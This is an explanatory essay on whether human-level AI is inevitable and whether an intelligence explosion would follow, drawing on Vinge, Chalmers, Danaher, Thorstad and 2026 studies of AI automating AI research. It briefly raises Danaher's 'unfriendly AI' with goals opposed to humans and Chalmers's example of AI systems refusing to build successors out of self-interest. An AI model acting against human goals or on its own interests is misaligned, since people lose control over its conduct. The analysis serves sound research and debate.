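# Whether human-level AI is inevitable, even if a technological singularity is not

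## Three separate questions about human-level AI

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that matches an average person across the range of intellectual work. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else does not qualify. "Human-equivalent AI" means the same thing, and the common term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means much the same. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the most capable humans in nearly every intellectual task. A technological singularity, as philosophers writing on it tend to use the term, is a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of AI designs a better one. This process is also called an intelligence explosion.

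People who ask whether human-level AI or a singularity is inevitable tend to ask three questions at once: whether a singularity would be good, whether human-level AI would cause one, and whether human-level AI will arrive at all. An answer to one settles less about the others than it seems to. Someone may expect machines as capable as people within a few decades, doubt that a singularity would follow, and have no view on whether one would be good. Being sure that a singularity would be a catastrophe is not evidence about whether one is coming. The second and third questions are especially hard to separate because the writer who gave "singularity" its present meaning treated the arrival of human-level AI and the singularity as nearly the same event.

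### Where the word comes from

The term "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The memoir covers the matter in one sentence, which paraphrases the conversation and does not mention thinking machines.

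In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats this reasoning as the root of the argument for a singularity.

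Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word and the idea together. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The dictionary's earliest printed example is also his, from *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his own writings, Vinge called that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He wrote in the *Omni* piece that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then become as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained that novelists could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war along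 the way to keep the world intelligible. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he said this unknowability was the reason for the name.

Vinge (1993) gave a fuller version in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. He wrote that if people can create human equivalence in a machine, there is "little doubt" that they can construct something more intelligent shortly thereafter. In the 2001 interview he again said that everything would change "very soon" once a human-equivalent intelligence exists. Readers who adopt Vinge's sense of "singularity" therefore also adopt his answer to the second question, and may start to mistake doubts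 about an explosion for doubts about human-level AI.

### Loose, core and strict senses

Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity." In the loose sense, it is any period of ever more rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the core sense, it is Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

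A simple calculation illustrates a singularity in the strict sense. Suppose a machine somewhat more intelligent than any human needs two years to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor also needs two years of working time for the next step, but at double speed that takes one calendar year. The step after that takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. After n generations, speed has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and intelligence by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, and both grow without limit as n increases. Chalmers adds that physics would impose limits, so he takes the calculation only as a reason to think that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human range in a short time.

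The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many believers in a singularity do not predict one in the mathematical sense. The function 1/(1 − t) has a mathematical singularity at t = 1. It equals 10 at t = 0.9 and 1,000 at t = 0.999, and it has no finite value at t = 1. The exponential function 2ᵗ also grows very fast, but it is finite at every date, so a prediction of exponential growth is not a prediction of a mathematical singularity. Walsh also quibbles that exponential growth on one scale of intelligence is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so any claim about explosive growth needs a scale that people have some reason to care about.

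The loose sense of "singularity" also has problems, since three schools of thought use the word differently, according to Yudkowsky (2007), one of the best-known advocates of the intelligence explosion. The first, which includes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change accelerates along smooth curves. The second, which includes Vinge, holds that the future becomes unpredictable once there are smarter-than-human minds. The third, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that smarter minds would create still smarter ones. Yudkowsky thinks that the mild versions of these views support each other but the strong versions conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that the future after that point is unpredictable and that those minds would speed up progress.

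Whether "human-level AI without a singularity" is an interesting claim depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. In the loose sense, sufficiently fast and bewildering change would count as a singularity even without human-level AI. In the strict sense, physics rules out a singularity whatever happens in AI. Only the core sense leaves the claim open to debate, and recent critics also address that sense. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) criticizes the hypothesis that self-improving AI agents will soon surpass the average person's intelligence by orders of magnitude, and he objects to the growth assumptions behind it.

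### Chalmers's argument as a map

Chalmers's definitions fix three rungs. He writes "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. For the purposes of the argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine that produced everything a capable person produces, with no inner experience at all, would count. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

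1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If it does, AI above the human level will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If that exists, superintelligence will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these long spans to make the premises conservative. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He supports the first premise with the prospect of emulating a brain and the fact that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, the second with the ease of improving most software, and the third with Good's reasoning.

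The claim depends heavily on the qualification "absent defeaters." Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacities to create intelligent systems. He names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Motivational defeaters occur when people or their machines do not want to continue the work or decide to stop it. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that any defeater will occur.

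Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define his terms. He also took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading the argument would be empty, since anything will happen if nothing gets in its way. Chalmers addresses both points in the published paper, where he defines his terms and explicitly refuses to count everything that would stop a singularity as a defeater. If human brains turn out to do something that no artefact can reproduce, or if each gain in intelligence makes the next one harder to get, the argument fails, and the "absent defeaters" condition does not save it.

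Chalmers assumes, as a matter of definition, that anyone who has a capacity, enough motivation to use it and reasonably favourable circumstances will use it. The first premise therefore comes down to the claim that people have, or within centuries will have, the capacity to make human-level AI. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there, but he does not think the distinction matters much. It does not affect the argument's validity, and a permanent shortage would have the same effect on whether human-level AI arrives under either description.

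A defeater can occur before human-level AI, between human-level AI and AI above the human level (AI+), or between AI+ and superintelligence. So human-level AI could arrive without a singularity following, even if all three premises are true. Chalmers gives the example of AI+ systems that decline to create successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they judge that successors would be against their interests. Human-level AI could also arrive without a singularity if the first premise is true and one of the other two is false.

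A singularity might also happen without human-level AI. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence would probably be easier to reach through "intelligence amplification", his term for making people smarter through networks and closer links with computers, than through AI alone. He also listed biological improvement of the brain as a possible way to reach it. Chalmers thinks enhanced brains might begin an intelligence explosion, though he suspects that anything with a biological core would be at best its first stage.

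Chalmers wanted anyone who rejected his conclusion to have to say where the argument fails. A journal gathered 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counted about four that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity as likely, about eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and about seven that were thoroughly sceptical. These were contributors to a symposium, so the counts don't show what experts in general think. Only three of the seven thorough sceptics engaged with the argument in detail, and they disputed different parts of it. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that AI can never reach the human level, which denies the first premise. Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that brains and their evolution may be too complex to reproduce in the time allowed, which denies only that premise's claim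 that AI will arrive "before long". Drew McDermott disputed the third premise, and one could accept that objection in full and still expect human-level AI.

### Danaher's three theses

John Danaher proposed a different division in *The Singularity* (2012), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He thought Chalmers's treatment was too narrow and too complex, and he wanted one that clearly showed why the subject might be a practical worry. His explosion thesis is that there will be an intelligence explosion. His unfriendliness thesis is that any AI above the human level is highly likely to have goals opposed to human ones, or to act against them. His inevitability thesis is that the creation of such an unfriendly AI is inevitable.

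Each thesis is one point on a scale. Danaher places three views below the explosion thesis, in descending order: AI will pass the human level without exploding, AI will reach the human level, and there will be no human-level AI. Someone who accepts all three theses, and also thinks that the unfriendly AI will have the power to achieve its goals, is committed to what he calls the AI-pocalypse. Other combinations of views lead to milder outcomes, some of them good.

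The inevitability thesis resembles the question of whether human-level AI will arrive, but it is narrower because it concerns only unfriendly AI above the human level. A person could therefore reject it while believing that nothing can stop human-level AI. One version of that rejection is what Danaher calls the "AI-husbandry" thesis, which holds that people can steer research away from unfriendly AI and towards friendly AI. It assumes that someone will build such AI. Only what he calls strong evitability, the view that people can avoid both friendly and unfriendly AI above the human level, has much to do with whether anyone can decline the technology. His scheme therefore splits the question of whether human-level AI will arrive between the lower levels of the first scale and the strong-evitability end of the third.

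Danaher's own opinions show how loosely "inevitable" can be used. He put the chance that AI will one day exceed the human level at about 0.75, thought such an AI more likely than not to be unfriendly, and said that he was most pessimistic about inevitability. His reason was that people will probably create a technology if it is feasible, offers a strategic advantage and comes with incentives to build it. But his estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that nobody ever builds AI above the human level. He believes that it is very likely and that there is no obvious way to prevent it.

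### What "inevitable" can mean

Danaher uses "inevitable" in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's sense of "unavoidable", which is a stronger claim than "going to happen". Walsh predicts superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but he does not argue that people could not prevent it if they tried. Much talk of inevitability confuses a forecast with a claim about what people can stop, and the word is used for at least four different claims.

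The weakest claim is that human-level AI is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in physics or in the nature of thought rules it out. Conditional inevitability is a stronger claim, that human-level AI will arrive unless something, called a defeater, prevents it. Chalmers's first premise takes this form. Practical inevitability adds that no defeater will prevent it, because nobody can or will stop the work for good. The last claim is that human-level AI will arrive by a given date.

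One can accept that human-level AI is possible in principle and still deny that it will be built. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which participants generally agreed that minds can exist in nonbiological material. Most of them thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed, which might leave the computers of the time short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off because designers could not cope with the complexity, and the singularity might never come. By the same reasoning, human-level AI might never be built because it is beyond engineers' abilities, even if no war, ban or loss of interest stops them.

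It is easy to hold that human-level AI is inevitable absent defeaters but not inevitable in practice, and Chalmers comes close to this position himself. He defends the conditional claim and declines to rule the defeaters out. In his commentary, the philosopher Jesse Prinz described superintelligence as "likely, but not quite inevitable", since natural disasters or a lack of motivation could get in the way. According to Chalmers's reply, Prinz then argued that a defeater is to be expected, because humans may be living in a simulation whose creators would probably destroy them before they became a threat. Chalmers objected that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also suggested that humans may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answered that this may be so, but that he was happy enough with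 the limited conclusion that a singularity will come absent defeaters. Both of Prinz's scenarios are consistent with all three of Chalmers's premises.

Danaher separated practical inevitability from timing. He saw no good way to avoid AI above the human level, and he did not care whether it was ten years off or a thousand. Failed predictions therefore weaken the case for inevitability less than they appear to. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, but the century ended without one. In 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Vinge's predicted window runs until 2030. If it passes without the event he predicted, his date will be wrong, but his other claim, that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", will be unaffected, because it rests on human competitiveness and has no deadline.

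The inference also fails in the opposite direction. Chalmers puts the odds of human-level AI this century at better than even, but he thinks people might still choose not to build it. The four claims also call for different evidence. Physics and the philosophy of mind bear on the first, and the state of research bears on the second. The evidence for the third is how governments, firms and scientists behave when they have reasons to stop, and the evidence for the fourth is trends and forecasters' track records.

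Well-known writers on the subject answer the three questions differently. Kurzweil and Vinge both expect human-level AI and a singularity, but Danaher counts Kurzweil among the optimists, while Vinge, asked how bad the post-human era could be, answered "pretty bad" and listed human extinction as one possibility. Walsh disagrees with both about the singularity. He expects machines to surpass the human level but doubts there will be a runaway increase in intelligence, and he thinks that without one the effects on society may be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists have predicted.

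| Holder | Will human-level AI arrive? | Would a singularity follow? | Would it be good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as Chalmers and Danaher describe him | Yes, by 2030 | Yes | Yes, on the whole |
| Vinge | Yes, if it is technically possible | Yes, shortly after | Perhaps very bad |
| Chalmers | Yes, within centuries, absent defeaters | Yes, within decades, absent defeaters | Left open |
| Walsh | Yes, with superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years | Doubtful | No verdict |
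| Bringsjord, as Chalmers reports him | No, AI cannot reach the human level | No | Does not arise |

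## Whether human-level AI would set off a singularity

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine far surpassed people at every intellectual activity, but he did not explain how a machine that only matches an average person would lead to one that far surpasses everyone. He also did not specify how much better each new machine would be than the last, or how long it would take to build. People who expect human-level AI disagree about the singularity because they make different assumptions about these details.

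### From human level to better designers

Chalmers argues that human-level AI would lead to more intelligent AI, because he expects engineers to reach the human level by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but it is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent, although emulated brains on fast hardware could help people look for a better method. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible to him, because people have been able to improve almost every program ever written.

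Walsh doubts that machine learning is so easy to extend. He argues that a system that learns to recognise speech does not thereby learn to improve its own learning algorithm. When he wrote, deep learning had transformed speech recognition and computer vision, mostly through larger data sets and larger neural networks, but people still had to work out every improvement to the algorithms. He adds that people also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning in general.

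Part of this objection is now out of date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists cases in which researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, help write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments that improve them. Walsh's distinction between doing a task and improving oneself still matters, because these contributions may be too small to produce an intelligence explosion.

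Walsh also sees no reason why the human level should be a tipping point. Believers in a singularity sometimes answer that people are the only creatures intelligent enough to design new intelligence. Walsh thinks this answer assumes what it is supposed to show, that people are intelligent enough to start the process. Chalmers agrees that an explosion need not begin at the human level. A less capable system could start one if it were good enough at designing its successors, though he thinks people are the clearest example of something with that ability. He also restates his argument without the word "intelligence", using instead one ability that systems can use to build successors with more of it, such as programming, and other abilities that people care about and that rise along with it, such as scientific reasoning.

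Under this restatement, human-level AI and a singularity are less closely linked. The average person cannot do AI research, so a machine that only matched the average person at everything would be little use in designing its successor. But a machine that did AI research extremely well might start an intelligence explosion even while it was worse than most people at other intellectual work.

To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain, so the thesis only has to hold for a few dozen steps. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence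 levels off about 21% above its starting point, even after infinitely many generations. Walsh makes the same point and thinks that AI systems have mostly followed this pattern so far, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards.

Chalmers defends the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He also says Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right. One anecdote can't support a claim about dozens of generations, and answering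 the question requires data on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

### How quickly the generations could follow

A singularity also has to be fast. In a "speed explosion", each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the last, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. Chalmers traces the idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who argued for it in 1985. The speed explosion is logically independent of the intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, and vice versa.

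Chalmers names relativity, quantum mechanics and the finite supply of energy as reasons why the series cannot continue forever. Practical limits would probably stop it much sooner, since by the twenty-first generation the schedule leaves about one minute to design, manufacture and install the new hardware. Ord shows more generally that capabilities cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If each generation takes a fixed time, even enormous improvements per generation do not produce a mathematical singularity. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop.

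Walsh objects that speed is a poor substitute for intelligence. Adapting an example of Vinge's, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers also does not count a machine as more intelligent just because it is faster, but he argues that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. A thousand years of competent research in one calendar year would change a great deal, even if no researcher were a genius.

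Intelligence might have a ceiling. Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper limit. Walsh sees no reason to think humans are close to the limits of intelligence, but also no reason to think the limits are far above them. He also notes that no increase in computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable, and that even exponential growth in performance is not enough for some algorithms. Both points are true, but people face the same barriers. A superintelligence only has to be far more intelligent than people, and a machine could be that without solving problems that no computer can solve.

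### The return to research

Economists who model the feedback loop often measure the efficiency of AI software rather than its intelligence. Efficiency here means how little computing power the software needs to reach a given level of performance. Let A be that efficiency and R the total amount of research done so far. In the simplest model, A = Rʳ, so efficiency doubles r times each time R doubles. Suppose AI then takes over all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run at once, so R grows at a rate proportional to A.

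Each time efficiency doubles, research therefore proceeds twice as fast, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency grows exponentially. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table's unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time at which efficiency becomes infinite |
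|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53 | Never |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling took six months, a thousandfold gain would take about three years with r at 1.2 and about 27 years with r at 0.7. So an r below 1 rules out acceleration but not a large improvement. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the infinities in the last column, and he reads them as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before growth becomes infinite.

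He has two further reservations. First, the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, which he calls a "labour explosion", but not gains in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Second, the sharp division at r = 1 comes partly from the choice of formula. If the growth of A were proportional to A × log A, for example, A would grow as a double exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time.

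### Falling research productivity

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first and each catch takes longer than the last. Artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain. He notes that American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. His main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

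Falling productivity does not rule out acceleration, however. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out, in discussing Bloom's findings, that progress can speed up in calendar time while each improvement takes more work, provided the amount of work grows quickly enough. The simple model already includes this effect. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much research as the last, but the doublings still come faster and faster because the AI workforce doubles each time.

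The semiconductor figures even suggest a high return. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteen-fold, or about four doublings, so r was about 5, far above the threshold. Chips are not AI software, and medicine and farming have had much lower returns. But semiconductors are Thorstad's best-documented example of ideas getting harder to find, and growth there would have accelerated if the researchers had been automated and had multiplied in step with transistor counts.

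The same figures complicate Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates AI's rate of progress by dividing design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. He supposes that computers had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, and infers that recalcitrance was falling. Thorstad rightly replies that the effort was not constant, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising. That conclusion holds if a unit of improvement is one doubling. But if a unit is a fixed number of transistors, as Bostrom's definition suggests, recalcitrance fell steeply, because the number of transistors added each year grew by a factor of millions while effort grew eighteen-fold.

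Thorstad makes a stronger case when he doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold in fifty years, and it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence always lags behind in this way, he argues, explosive growth in intelligence would need even more extreme growth in the resources it depends on.

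How serious this is depends on how much each gain in performance speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures performance with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of the computing power used for training adds only about 4.5 points, as Thorstad would expect. Progress could still accelerate if each point makes AI research sufficiently more productive, so a linear rise on the index does not settle the question. This approach also answers Walsh's complaint that claims of explosive growth depend on the scale, because the strength of the feedback loop is the same however one scales the index.

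Thorstad's remaining argument is that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and he considers sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence an extraordinary claim. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, while doubling every two years would take twenty. In the example he takes from Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. A prediction like that does need very good evidence. Chalmers's version needs less evidence, because he allows decades for the step to superintelligence, and steady doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold gain within that time.

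Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which is valid as long as progress is steady. They assume that efficiency triples every year, and that research staff and computing power for experiments roughly triple too, which puts r at about 1. They also list two studies of the whole training process, which estimated that efficiency grows 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Another study they list, of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, found yearly gains of 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones. If research effort triples every year, those four figures imply that r is about 1.1, 2.1, 0.8 and 0.4. This evidence can't show whether fully automated research would accelerate or slow down.

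### Computers, experiments and data

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks would apply even if r were well above 1. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would get at most ten times faster. He thinks one such bottleneck is enough to stop an intelligence explosion, and cites the time it takes to mine materials, generate power and build factories. Chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across.

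In AI research, the most obvious obstacle is the need for experiments. Researchers usually find out whether an idea works by training models, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments. If a million AI researchers were added to the same stock of chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. They might make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, but nobody knows by how much. Two of those colleagues, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

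Some algorithmic progress may also depend on ever larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025, discussed by Cunningham and colleagues) found that improvements in pretraining have helped large models more than small ones. If better algorithms always require more computing power, even very good new ones would be of limited use until someone built the computers to exploit them. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their computers kept getting larger. If computing power stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on small computers.

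Data could run short too, although AI systems might help to produce more of it. AI may also improve some parts of the training process more than others. If training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper but cannot help with the other, the total cost falls by just under half. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a real acceleration that stalls once the part AI can improve costs almost nothing. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell, another co-author, argues that limits on how much work researchers can do in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research and development.

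Money could loosen some of these limits. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop through software. Thorstad may also overstate how much one bottleneck limits progress. In his own example, the process still becomes ten times faster before the bottleneck stops the speedup. If AI research sped up that much, a decade of progress would take a year, which many people would call an explosion even if the speedup ended there.

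### How much AI contributes to AI research

*AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading AI developers believed they had reached the threshold of the singularity, which it defined as the moment machines begin accelerating their own evolution. Under that definition, even a modest contribution by AI to AI research would count as a singularity. A research note by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes similar confusion over "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use the phrase for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback that causes faster-than-exponential growth or for research that AI does entirely by itself.

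AI clearly contributes to AI research in the weakest of these senses. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Anthropic's systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, compared with 1% five months earlier, according to a company figure reported in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described on his blog.

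These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. The automated 26% could be work that people already did quickly. Evidence on speed is weaker and mostly self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers in a METR survey put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff put theirs at about 4 times, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate. In an influential 2025 experiment, AI made experienced software developers less productive. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at making research decisions. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

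METR tested AI agents more directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% gain took them about 16 hours of work. METR then gave six AI models a version that contestants had already highly optimised, and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but the agents' contributions were small. This result would be expected if AI can make only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) models this idea by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, it speeds up the start of the harvest, but people have to pick the rest.

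Cunningham and colleagues use evidence of this kind to test whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. With r at 1, progress is self-sustaining in their model only if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold between the two, each point added about 9%, which is below the threshold. The gains from the METR survey would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

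The gap is less reassuring than it looks. If software efficiency grows tenfold each year, as one estimate above suggests, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Each point is also probably contributing more over time, because an extra point adds more when AI can already do much of the work. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If so, research effort has been growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r. The METR note, by two of the authors, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft, and says they "cannot rule out" a rapid and extended acceleration because the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

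The GovAI paper, co-written by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, among others, expresses more concern. It says that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, since AI systems can be copied and run in parallel. According to the paper, preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and compress years of progress into months or less. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, says it also names limits on hardware, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns as things that could stop the feedback. The paper's conclusion is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and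 colleagues, because they studied the AI of the past two years, whereas the paper considers what would happen if AI did all of the research, although millions of artificial researchers would still have to share the chips.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not amount to a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Chalmers raised a similar worry in 2010, that programming ability might explode without other abilities doing the same. AI could become extremely good at tasks with quick, clear tests of success, such as mathematics and making code run faster, but improve slowly at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also describe how a narrow acceleration might become broad, if a system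 searching for better benchmark scores discovered an algorithm that could learn new tasks from very few examples.

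## The case that machines will do what brains do

The doubts about an intelligence explosion don't bear on whether human-level AI will arrive. The most direct reason to expect it is that human-level intelligence already exists in human brains and evolved without a designer. Chalmers bases an argument for his first premise on each of these facts. He also mentions machine learning, a route to human-level AI that copies neither the brain nor its evolution.

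### The emulation argument

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers's argument from emulation has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

It follows that, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

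Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. Every other organ in the body appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees little evidence that the brain is an exception. The premise does not depend on the brain working like a digital computer. If brains relied on quantum processes that no ordinary program can compute, engineers might still build a device that uses the same processes. Denying the premise requires a stronger claim, such as that a nonphysical mind affects the brain in ways that nothing artificial could reproduce.

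Chalmers supports the second premise in two ways. In principle, a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating all of a machine's microscopic processes would reproduce the machine. In practice, people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, and he sees no limit to this progress. The first argument doesn't help engineers much, because simulating every molecule in a brain would take far more computing power than anyone has. The premise therefore depends on whether a much coarser copy, perhaps of the neurons and their connections, would behave the same way.

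The third premise is almost true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. An emulation of an average person's brain would do roughly what that person does, including intellectual work.

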